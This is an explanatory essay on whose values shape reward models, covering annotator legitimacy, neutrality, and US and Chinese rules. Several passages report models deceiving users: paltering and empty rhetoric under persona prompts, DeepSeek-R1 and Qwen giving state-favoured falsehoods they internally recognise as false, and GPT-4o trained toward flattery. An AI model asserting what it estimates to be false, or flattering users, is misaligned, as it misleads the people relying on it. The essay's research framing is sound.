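Evidence about reasoning outside data analysis is thinner and more mixed. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of how models judge politicians' posts, cites Dash and colleagues' (2026) finding that models with political personas judge evidence by how well it fits the assigned identity. It also cites Park and Kim's (2025) finding that naming a news outlet changes how biased a model considers an unchanged article. This second effect may not be motivated reasoning, since an outlet's record is some evidence about its articles. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated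 four studies of political reasoning and found that the models didn't behave as people do, so motivated reasoning in people is a poor guide to when models will do something similar.

### Instructions or training?

The data-analyst experiments changed the models' instructions, not their training. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a persona is an experimental condition and doesn't show that a model has stable political beliefs. Its effect may disappear once the paragraph that assigns it is deleted. The persona studies show that a model can reason towards a favoured conclusion, but not that rewards in training have made it favour one.

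Liang and colleagues also tested how instructions affect larger models than the two in their shopping experiment. When they added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions, the share of Llama-3.3-70b's answers that contained paltering rose from 0 to 19 per cent, and the share with empty rhetoric rose from 4 to 36 per cent. In a separate test on advice and product recommendations, instructing models to reason before answering increased both, so it is not a reliable way to reduce them.

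Researchers have found that models trained by reinforcement learning to make safe or risky choices came to justify those choices even when instructed to do the opposite.

Researchers could separate the effect of rewards from that of instructions by training copies of one model with opposite rewards, then giving both copies the same neutral instructions and data. If their conclusions differed, the instructions couldn't be responsible. The studies of data analysts didn't do this. *Many AI Analysts* found that different models sometimes disagreed under the same persona, but those models differ in pretraining and ability as well as in what their developers rewarded.

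### Chinese models on restricted subjects

Chinese rules restrict what chatbots may say about politics, so models from Chinese developers offer a test outside the laboratory. Pan and Xu found that these models refuse politically sensitive questions more often than models from elsewhere, and that their answers are shorter and less accurate (summarised in Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*).

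DeepSeek-R1 is especially useful here because it normally writes out its reasoning before its final answer. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 questions in English that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7 per cent of them and answered the rest with stock responses favourable to China. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has always been part of China. R1 therefore seldom told users that it was withholding something, although the study can't show how often it censors its answers, because the researchers kept only questions that it had censored. In nearly all these cases, state policy determined what the model presented as true.

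The censored answers came with no written reasoning to compare them with. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in refusals by DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller version. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning on harmless questions, it refused only 3 out of 100. Missing reasoning therefore seems to accompany the refusals but is probably not their main cause.

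Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found differences between R1's reasoning and its answers. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics on which the authorities had censored articles. It gave no answer on 12 topics. On another 72, its reasoning mentioned the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened with any of 20 comparison topics.

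The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and asked it to continue. R1's own answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "objective" that appeared in V3's. On broad social themes, R1 more often used "innovation", a word used frequently in the state newspaper *People's Daily*.

This result doesn't contradict that of Naseh and colleagues, who counted an answer as censored only if the reasoning was missing. Both have limits, since an answer can discuss a topic without repeating its key words, and V3 may have restrictions of its own. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's online service, so they couldn't tell whether the model's training or a separate filter had changed the answers. Naseh and colleagues report that censorship persists when people run R1 on their own computers, so an online filter can't be the whole explanation.

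Casademunt and colleagues tested more directly what models estimate to be true. They asked two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The answers often contained falsehoods but were occasionally correct. When the researchers showed a model its own answers and attributed them to another system, the model identified the false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. But when they asked the smaller model directly about its last answer, it reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

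A classifier trained on the models' activations for unrelated statements could also detect many of the false answers. Together, these results suggest that the models' assertions no longer matched their estimates. Letting the models reason before answering did not significantly change how honest they were.

The questions were unusual, however, because the researchers chose ones that the models answered with low accuracy. They preferred those that sometimes drew a true answer, which favours cases where the models kept the knowledge. They used GPT-4.1 mini's answers, checked by Google's Gemini, as the standard of truth. One of the researchers works for Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers.

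*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) suggests that restrictions can also affect the probabilities researchers use to infer a model's estimates. An 8-billion-parameter model strongly favoured the true statement that the Chinese government sent soldiers against protesters in 1989, but strongly favoured false statements over the true one that China censors discussion of the massacre. Two examples are weak evidence, and a sentence may have a low probability because training discouraged the wording rather than because the model estimates the claim to be false.

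None of these studies can show that a reward caused the falsehoods. The developers could have filtered the pretraining text, trained the models to imitate approved answers, or rewarded such answers. Removing facts from the pretraining text would leave a model unable to state them. Qwen's occasional correct answers therefore suggest that, at least on those questions, the restriction came from later training.

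## Whose values may decide which output is preferred?

When DeepSeek-R1 outputs the claim that Taiwan has always been part of China, it repeats the Chinese government's position, and few people outside China would say that a government is entitled to decide such an answer. But judging whether a joke is offensive or an answer is too blunt requires relying on somebody's values. Developers often leave these judgments to annotators. According to Coyne, whether annotators have any right to make them depends on what the developer has hired them to do.

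### Three jobs an annotator might have

On the first of Coyne's three accounts, extension, annotators apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They should answer as the developer would, and a developer who disagrees with them can overrule them. On the evidence account, annotators know something the developer doesn't, either about the facts or about what a community thinks, so it would be irrational for the developer to ignore them.

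On the authority account, annotators decide on behalf of a population. The developer has a reason to follow their verdict because of who they are, even if it thinks they are wrong. A lone annotator lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group could have it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to accept its decisions.

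| Account | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the developer's own answers | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether annotators agree with one another | Usually a single verdict |
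| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Use neither of these checks | Record the share who say yes |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Use neither of these checks | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the starting point |

The usual checks don't suit the last two rows because people in a divided population will disagree however carefully they work. Removing annotators who often disagree with the developer makes sense for extension, but a group selected that way couldn't claim to represent anyone else. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, a jury's verdict binds people partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because the court picks jurors at random.

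Real projects often mix the accounts without saying so. If a company tells annotators only to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third their neighbours' standards. The reward model then learns from a mixture of all three. Coyne is more worried about companies that claim to have let experts or the public decide but keep most of the control. When the model does harm, such a company can seem less responsible than it is.

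### Sixty votes out of a hundred

Suppose 100 annotators judge a joke about a religious minority and 60 call it offensive. On the extension account, the vote matters only as evidence of how the developer's staff would judge the joke, so staff who read it and disagree with the majority can discard the result.

If offensiveness were a matter of fact, the vote could be strong evidence. Suppose each annotator is right 55 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the developer starts with even odds. Each vote for "offensive" multiplies the odds that the output is offensive by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each vote against divides them by the same number. The 40 votes against cancel out 40 of the 60 votes for "offensive". The remaining 20 give odds of (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1, so recording a single verdict seems reasonable. But if the 100 annotators belong to ten groups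 of ten whose members always vote alike, there are only ten independent votes, split 6 to 4, and the odds are only about 1.5 to 1.

Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so the 60 per cent is itself the finding. With a random sample of 100, the true share probably lies between about 50 and 70 per cent. Recording only "offensive" would hide the disagreement and affect the reward. If the same 60 people prefer a milder joke, the Bradley–Terry rule sets its reward ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points, above the original's. If the developer records only that the milder joke won, the rule sets no limit on this gap, and training keeps widening it until something else stops it.

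On the authority account, the annotators have answered the wrong question. Some of the 60 who find the joke offensive may still think that a chatbot should be able to tell it. The developer has to ask the annotators whether it should, then decide how large a majority is enough. People who lose a vote have more reason to accept majority rule if they can expect to win others, but a small minority may never win. Suppose 20 of the annotators belong to the religious minority, and 18 of them call the joke offensive, compared with 42 of the other 80. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the share calling it offensive from 60 to 71 per cent. The evidence and authority accounts might justify this weighting, but the extension account probably would not.

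### Separating truth from harm

Coyne mainly advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the account that suits each one. People with medical knowledge would judge whether a dose is correct, and a sample of the community would show what people find offensive. The developer could decide whether the model sounds excited or neutral, because no fact settles that question and outsiders have little claim to a say. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard exists, either the developer or a representative group could decide.

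Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller can damage the liver. One answer gives the correct figure, and another gives a much lower one to frighten people away from an overdose. An annotator who has to judge truth and harm in a single verdict may prefer the false figure because it seems safer. If the developer splits the task, pharmacists can reject the false figure, and other annotators can then consider whether the model should give the correct figure, withhold it, or add a crisis line number. Concern about harm still affects whether and how the model answers, but it is no longer a reason to prefer a false figure.

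The split is imperfect, because whether the correct figure does harm depends partly on facts, such as how many of the people asking are parents whose child has swallowed some tablets. The developer also has to combine the verdicts, and if it adds up scores for truth and harm, the false figure could still get the highest total. Coyne admits that the proposal doesn't settle how to weigh one dimension against another. He suggests asking the same question again, this time whether the developer's judgement, evidence or an authorised group should decide the weights. The question could recur indefinitely, but in this case the developer needn't weigh truth against harm. The model can always decline to give the figure, so the developer can require every factual answer to be accurate and let concern about harm decide among the remaining responses.

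One of Coyne's examples shows why the order matters. He would let a representative group decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He grants that the question has a factual answer but thinks that refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy. The group might reasonably tell the model not to answer, but its decision would not change who won.

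### The case for many perspectives

González Barman and colleagues argue that annotators with varied values and backgrounds would make models fairer and more reliable. They draw on Longino's view that people produce knowledge together, and that how they organise the work affects its quality. A firm that wants to know its weaknesses will learn more by asking staff at every level than by asking only its directors. Annotators with similar backgrounds may likewise share blind spots.

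A defender of the value-free ideal might object that letting in more people's values makes the result less objective. González Barman and colleagues answer with two of the eight senses of objectivity that Douglas distinguishes, neither of which requires anyone to be free of values. Value-neutral objectivity means taking a position that is balanced across a range of values. A group's conclusions can have interactive objectivity if they come from open discussion among people with different outlooks.

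They therefore suggest that annotators needn't try to be balanced. Some could judge openly as liberals and others as conservatives, and combining their judgements would provide the balance. But diversity by itself does not give a reward model interactive objectivity, because annotators who work alone and have their choices averaged by a formula are not discussing them. González Barman and colleagues propose ways to add discussion, such as having annotators consider one another's views and revise their own over several rounds. They also want a varied panel to write the instructions and deal with unclear cases. These changes would make the process much slower and more expensive than just collecting annotators' choices.

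Their pluralism has limits. Douglas allows the exclusion of extreme positions, such as racist and sexist ones, and González Barman and colleagues don't want such values to guide annotators either. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point, because many countries have accepted it, at least in law, but they concede that its interpretation is controversial and that it would be hard to apply. A panel can't set these limits simply by including everyone, because somebody has to choose its members first.

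Diversity of values also does not by itself improve judgements of fact. A panel of Catholics, Marxists and libertarians is no more likely to be right about pharmacology than a panel of Catholics. If people in every group believe that coughing stops heart attacks, consulting more groups adds votes for the mistake. In the calculation about the joke, if annotators were right only 45 per cent of the time, a 60 to 40 majority would be evidence against the majority's answer.

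González Barman and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They cite research in which GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 per cent in March 2023 to 51 per cent in June. They ask whether feedback from a wider range of users could affect accuracy. The fall doesn't show that such feedback did, since OpenAI may have changed many other things.

Their answer is to give more weight to annotators who know the subject and have a record of being trustworthy. The weights could differ greatly. A vote from a doctor who is right 95 per cent of the time multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 19, so about fifteen lay annotators who are right 55 per cent of the time would have to vote the other way to outweigh it. This again assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and diversity can help with factual questions by making shared mistakes less likely.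 Women who entered primatology, for example, noticed errors that their male colleagues had shared. But an annotator's social position is unlikely to help much with questions about prime numbers. The case for pluralism is therefore strongest where values or experience affect what people notice, and expertise should count for more elsewhere.

### What developers and researchers have done

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, is an early example of extension. Its researchers wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences", and selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. González Barman and colleagues reproduce the results of a voluntary survey of the roughly forty contractors. Of those who answered, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The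 percentages suggest that only about 19 people replied. The contractors were not a cross-section of any population, but the extension account does not require that. OpenAI later collected ratings from ChatGPT users around the world, although people who rate answers may differ from those who don't.

In its 2022 paper on helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic instead hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd" and did not filter its crowdworkers by how often they agreed. Coyne classes this as evidence. But Anthropic's researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in a chat channel, so the company's own views could affect the results.

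The finished datasets are a weaker guide to whose values prevailed than one might expect. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited three of them: Anthropic's, one from OpenAI's WebGPT project, and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM. Five researchers sorted 6,501 items from Anthropic's data into seven categories of value, then used these labels to train a classifier for the rest. People who checked 500 of the classifier's labels judged 84 per cent correct. "Wisdom and knowledge" was the largest category in all three datasets, accounting for 78 per cent of WebGPT, 67 per cent of Alpaca and 34 per cent of the preferred answers in Anthropic's data. "Justice and human or animal rights" was the smallest, at 0.04, 0.17 and 1.76 per cent respectively.

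These figures don't show that annotators preferred knowledge to justice, because the labels seem to describe what a conversation is about more than what anyone valued in it. For example, the team used the label "wisdom and knowledge" for a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel. In Anthropic's data, justice and rights accounted for 1.76 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers. For the other two datasets, Obi and colleagues analysed only one answer to each question, so they couldn't compare preferred answers with rejected ones. Still, 1.76 per cent of Anthropic's preferred answers is only about 3,000, so relatively few judgements shape what the reward model learns about justice. The team also found some preferred answers that would be hard to defend, including one that went along with a request to make society less beneficial to women.

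Researchers seldom say whose values a model should follow. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers published between 2016 and 2024 in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Of these papers, 91 per cent did not identify the people whose values the model should follow, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. In 82 per cent, preferences were used as a proxy for values. Only 29 papers gave the number of people who had rated outputs.

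The percentages are rough. Two reviewers read each paper and agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most papers fell into the same category. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another reason for caution is that the reviewers found their papers by following citations of four well-known ones. But 79 per cent is a large enough majority that a stricter review would probably reach the same general conclusion.

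Smart and colleagues also describe a trend towards using models instead of people to rate outputs, because people are slow and expensive. This makes it harder to tell whose values influence the ratings. In Coyne's analysis of Constitutional AI, the written principles extend the developer's judgement, but the model interprets them using its pretraining text. The values of the many unknown people who wrote that text may therefore influence the ratings, although nobody selected those people as annotators.

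### What could make a choice legitimate?

A company can claim the right to choose because the chatbot is its product. Coyne gives this claim some weight, since the company's reputation depends on how its model talks to people. Leaving the choice with the company also makes clear who must answer for any harm. The main objection is that a few unelected people would influence what millions of users read, and their commercial interests may conflict with those users' interests. Dung warns of "alignment washing", in which companies do alignment research to improve their image but avoid methods that would reduce their profits. The company's claim is therefore strong when the choice concerns tone, but much weaker when an honest answer could hurt its sales.

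Public endorsement would reduce the power of those few people. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, which may be a representative one, chooses the model's principles. Dung recommends citizens' panels, large representative groups that hear from experts before deliberating. But the public can endorse an injustice or a mistake, so Dung would treat a panel's verdict as one consideration among several, including ethical argument. It is also unclear which public should decide for a chatbot used worldwide. González Barman and colleagues think a globally representative panel is hardly feasible, because researchers don't know enough about many of the populations it would have to represent.

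Users could instead choose for themselves. Someone who dislikes reassurance could switch it off, and a hospital could demand more certainty than a quiz player does. People who disagree would not have to accept one another's preferences. This works well for tone, and could work for evidential thresholds if models learned to follow them more closely than they did in the experiments with stated penalties. The main objection is that a user's choice can affect other people. A parent who asks to hear only comforting things about a child's fever is risking the child's health. Many users will also never change a setting, especially when frightened, so they will get the developer's default.

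Dung thinks alignment researchers should state their value assumptions and point out which ones are controversial. A promise to make AI "ethical" is too vague, because people who disagree about almost everything could agree to it. Other researchers, ethicists and members of the public should examine the assumptions. He also wants more public funding, because a few companies do most of the leading research and may distort the field's priorities, as tobacco companies did when they funded research that suited them. Dung is writing about research, but a developer could apply the same remedies to a reward by publishing its instructions to annotators and explaining how it selected them and combined their votes.

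Openness doesn't make a bad value acceptable, as Dung recognises. Winsberg doubts that openness can tell people what they need to know. In his example of the pedestrian and the truck, suppose the expert reveals which brand of speed detector the advice to cross relied on. The pedestrian still can't tell whether the expert was cautious enough. It would help more to know how highly the expert values the pedestrian's life compared with reaching the other side. Even a rough figure would reveal an adviser with very different priorities from the pedestrian's, but Winsberg's objection to Parker applies here too, because there would be too many such figures to list.

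A developer could partly avoid this problem by giving outside researchers access to the reward model. The researchers could use it to score thousands of pairs of answers and measure how much it rewards reassurance at the expense of accuracy, without asking anyone to describe their values. Although the scores would not show whose values were responsible, they would show which qualities are rewarded and therefore affect the answers users get.

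## Can a model be required to be neutral?

Outside researchers could measure which values a reward model favours, but some customers want it to favour none. Since July 2025, the United States government has had a policy of buying only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. China, by contrast, requires public chatbots to uphold values the state has chosen. Whether a developer can meet the American requirement depends on what "neutral" means, and people use the word for at least four different demands.

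### Four meanings of neutrality

Suppose a user asks, "Should the state require parents to vaccinate their children against measles?" Part of the answer is factual. The vaccine protects well against measles and does not cause autism. But these facts don't settle how far the state may overrule parents. Suppose also that 80 per cent of people in the user's country support a requirement, 20 per cent oppose it, and 25 per cent believe that the vaccine causes autism.

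| Demand | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on facts | State that the vaccine works and does not cause autism |
| Silence on contested values | Give the facts but take no side on whether the state should require vaccination |
| Equal treatment of opposing sides | Present the case for and against with equal care and at equal length |
| Matching the spread of public opinion | Give supporters four-fifths of the space, or take their side in four answers out of five |

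Accuracy conflicts with equal treatment because the facts support one side more than the other. Opponents can argue from parental freedom without saying anything false, but some rely on the false claim that vaccines cause autism, and correcting it weakens only their side. A model required to make both sides look equally strong would have to leave that claim uncorrected or exaggerate some weakness in the case for vaccination.

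If 80% of the public takes one side of a question and 20% takes the other, equal treatment gives each side half the space, while matching public opinion gives the majority four times as much as the minority. If a developer also applied the matching rule to facts, and a quarter of the public believed that the MMR vaccine causes autism, a quarter of the model's answers would say that it does. A developer could instead have the model stay silent on contested values, but somebody must first decide which values are contested, and hardly anyone wants a model to stay silent on whether slavery was wrong. A silent model also couldn't help a student write a speech for one side of a debate.

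Each demand needs a different reward, and it is hard to reward a model for reflecting the spread of public opinion. Suppose 80 per cent of citizens support the requirement, and a model earns a point whenever its verdict matches that of a citizen picked at random. If the model supports the requirement 80 per cent of the time, it earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68 points. If it always supports the requirement, it earns an average of 0.8. The model therefore earns most by always giving the majority's view.

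Ordinary RLHF can reproduce the spread of opinion, but only under special conditions. If 80 per cent of annotators prefer the answer that supports the requirement, the Bradley–Terry rule gives that answer a reward ln(80/20), or about 1.39, higher than the other. If the reference model was evenly split, the trained model would then support the requirement 80 per cent of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.5, the odds of support would rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent of the time. A minority's view can almost disappear from a model's answers even if the annotators represented the country perfectly.

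### The American rules on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires that they not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

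The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users requested images. If a user wants a picture of the people who signed the American constitution, such an image misrepresents the facts, so a requirement of accuracy is enough to justify the complaint.

But the order's description of DEI includes not only suppressing facts about race or sex but also "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether employers respond differently to identical job applications from black and white candidates is an empirical question. Calling the resulting pattern "systemic racism" may add a judgement about what is unjust, which makes it a mixed claim. A developer who trained a model to avoid these concepts entirely could cause it to omit or deny relevant findings, contrary to the first principle. The order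 also names a dogma from only one side of American politics, which is hard to reconcile with treating opposing sides equally.

The second principle is less strict than its name suggests. The order directs the budget office to let vendors comply by being open about ideological judgements, for example by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). A company could therefore keep a partisan judgement and publish it. This is closer to Dung's demand that researchers state their values than to any of the four kinds of neutrality. The ban also covers only judgements that are built in intentionally. Llama's preference for "freedom" would probably be exempt, since perhaps nobody chose it, although users would get the same answers if somebody had.

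The budget office's December 2025 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must obtain from a vendor at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency may also request details of training that affects factual accuracy, the content that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government.

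The guidance doesn't specify which answers developers should reward. A company could use annotators, written principles or automatic checks, provided it can document enough of the process to satisfy the agency. Vought also recognises that the importance of each of the two principles varies by product. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than ideological neutrality.

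Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. Two important buyers have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, rewrote its standard contract clause twice. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the principles and named DEI as a forbidden dogma. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance rather than just make efforts. It also listed ways ideological content might enter a model, including fine-tuning and the selection of training data.

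The final clause, which the GSA issued on 28 September, is much milder. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* explains that contractors now have a single duty, to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause no longer bans them from building in partisan judgements. But the government may suspend a model's use at any time, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that it may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

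The Pentagon kept both principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported on 23 October that its guidance gives contracting officers standard wording for tenders and contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* adds that the guidance makes compliance mandatory but lets officials adapt the wording to the purchase. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an output that seems to break the principles. A company selling the same model to both agencies may therefore have to promise neutrality to one and only reasonable efforts at accuracy to the other.

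None of this directly binds a company that sells only to the public. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But a developer may not want to train one model for officials and another for everyone else. FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models* quotes Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, who expects federal purchasing to put significant pressure on product design, especially at smaller firms that depend more on government customers.

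### China's core socialist values

China regulates every generative AI service open to the mainland public, not only those the government buys. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of values. They must not generate illegal content, such as material that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

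The same rules also require providers to take effective measures to make outputs more accurate and reliable, and to increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Providers must write clear rules for annotators that meet the requirements of the Measures, train the annotators, and check samples of their work. If a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it and correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model. The authorities can also require a provider to explain its annotation rules. The law thus gives the state a way to bring its values into the comparisons from which a reward model learns.

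A more detailed national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since November 2025. It separates "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to perform tasks, from "safety" annotation, which makes its answers safer. Functional annotation must produce accurate and objective data. Safety annotation should cover 31 listed risks, and at least one reviewer must approve every item. Developers must treat the safety of outputs as one of the main measures of quality during training, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of outputs must be free of all 31 risks.

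"Safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm, according to the introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). This is an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of a draft companion standard on training data. The draft's list of risks begins with content that violates socialist core values.

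Separating the two kinds of annotation resembles Coyne's advice to judge truth and harm separately, but the Measures contain no exception for true statements that harm the nation's image. A model could avoid both false statements and forbidden true ones by refusing to answer, but the standard also limits refusals. Models must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and must answer all others. This pressures developers to reward approved answers to borderline questions, whether or not those answers are true. DeepSeek-R1's behavior is consistent with this pressure, since it openly refused few of the questions it censored, but researchers tested it before the standard took effect.

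The standard defines accuracy partly as agreement with accepted views, since developers have to make outputs conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two usually agree, but if most people believed that coughing stops a heart attack, an answer about it could not conform to both. It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply these requirements. In its introduction to the standard, CSET doubts that they can enforce the more stringent ones, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

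American government contractors must now disclose whether anyone has modified a model to comply with a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. That would include a model trained to satisfy the Chinese Measures. From the disclosure, an American agency would learn that state values may have influenced the model's answers, but not which answers are wrong.

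### What developers say they reward

Developers have written their own principles. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, covers truth-seeking and even-handedness. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, covers objectivity. xAI, which makes the Grok models, says its aim is truth-seeking.

These words are compatible with very different rewards. Truth-seeking mainly requires accuracy and even-handedness mainly requires equal treatment, so a developer who adopts both has to decide which comes first when the evidence favours one side. "Objectivity" can mean either of these, or silence about values. In the vaccination example, one annotator might think an objective answer firmly corrects the claim about autism, while another might think it reports the claim as one side's view, and both could say they were following the instructions.

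A written principle also expresses only what the developer intends. OpenAI did not intend to reward flattery when it added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o. Finding out whether a model is even-handed requires testing its answers.

### How to measure political slant

Vought mentions one method, testing pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester writes two requests that differ only in the side they take, such as "Write a speech in favour of higher taxes on the rich" and "Write a speech against higher taxes on the rich". The tester then checks whether the model accepts both requests and argues both sides equally well.

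Suppose a model treats both sides equally in 80 of 100 pairs, favours the left in 15 and favours the right in 5. It is even-handed 80 per cent of the time and leans left overall by 10 points. A second model treats both sides equally in 60 pairs and favours each side in 20. Its overall lean is zero, but it treats the sides unequally twice as often as the first model does. Someone who worries about a chatbot swaying an election may prefer the second model, while someone who thinks every user deserves equal help will prefer the first.

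Choosing the pairs involves a value judgement too. Speeches for and against higher taxes make a reasonable pair, because people who accept the same facts can disagree about taxation. But a tester who pairs "Explain why the measles vaccine is safe" with "Explain why the measles vaccine causes autism" will mark down an accurate model for treating the two requests differently. The tester has to decide which disagreements deserve equal treatment, and that is often what the two sides are arguing about. Somebody also has to judge whether two speeches are equally good, and if the judge is another language model, its own leanings can affect the score.

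A second method is to ask users which way an answer leans. This measures how people perceive the answer, so the result depends on who is asked. Suppose that supporters of a left-wing party rate an answer 0, meaning balanced, and supporters of a right-wing party rate it as leaning one point to the left. The average lean is 0.5 if the panel is split equally between the parties, but 0.8 if 80 per cent of the panel supports the right-wing party. Giving the parties equal weight treats the midpoint between them as neutral, but that midpoint can move after an election and differs between countries.

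Users' ratings can also conflict with accuracy. People who believe that vaccines cause autism may well think a correct answer is slanted against them. If a developer rewarded answers for seeming balanced to everyone, the model could get a higher reward by saying that scientists are still divided on the question. The wish to appear neutral would then play a direct role in which answers are rewarded, just as kindness does when an annotator prefers a comforting falsehood.

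Researchers can compare a reward model's scores for left-leaning and right-leaning statements, as Fulay and colleagues did. But equal scores are the right target only if the two sets of statements are equally true.

Developers often run such tests themselves. They know their models well and can test a new version before anyone else sees it, but they also choose the topics, the judges and the score that counts as good. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, criticises the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own models. It helps if an agency asks for the method as well as the results, but a vendor may have tried several methods and reported the one with the most flattering results. An agency would reduce this problem by running its own tests.

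The GSA has reserved the right to run its own automated tests, but a test for "unsolicited ideological content" needs a definition of ideology. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, supports testing for bias but does not know exactly what this phrase means. McSherry worries that officials could label a subject ideological and then refuse to work with companies whose models discuss it. For example, a user might ask why one district has more measles than another, and the model might mention that fewer parents in the first district vaccinate their children. One official might see this as the explanation the user wanted, while another might see it as unsolicited support for compulsory vaccination.

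### Is an impossible standard still useful?

Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that full political neutrality is impossible for AI but that developers can approximate it. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told FedScoop that the American purchasing requirement was "an impossible standard".

The vaccination example supports the claim of impossibility, because no answer can give the two sides equal space and also divide the space 80 to 20. Even a developer who chose only one of the four demands would have to decide what counts as a fact, a contested value, a side or the public. Refusing to answer also has political effects, since a user whose model won't discuss a new vaccination law may be left with only what a neighbour said about it.

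Sikorski's reply about impartial juries applies here, because a less biased model can be better than a more biased one even if no model is perfectly neutral. But people who compare juries mostly share one idea of impartiality, whereas a change that makes a model more neutral by one standard may make it less neutral by another. So it isn't always clear which of two models is closer to the ideal.

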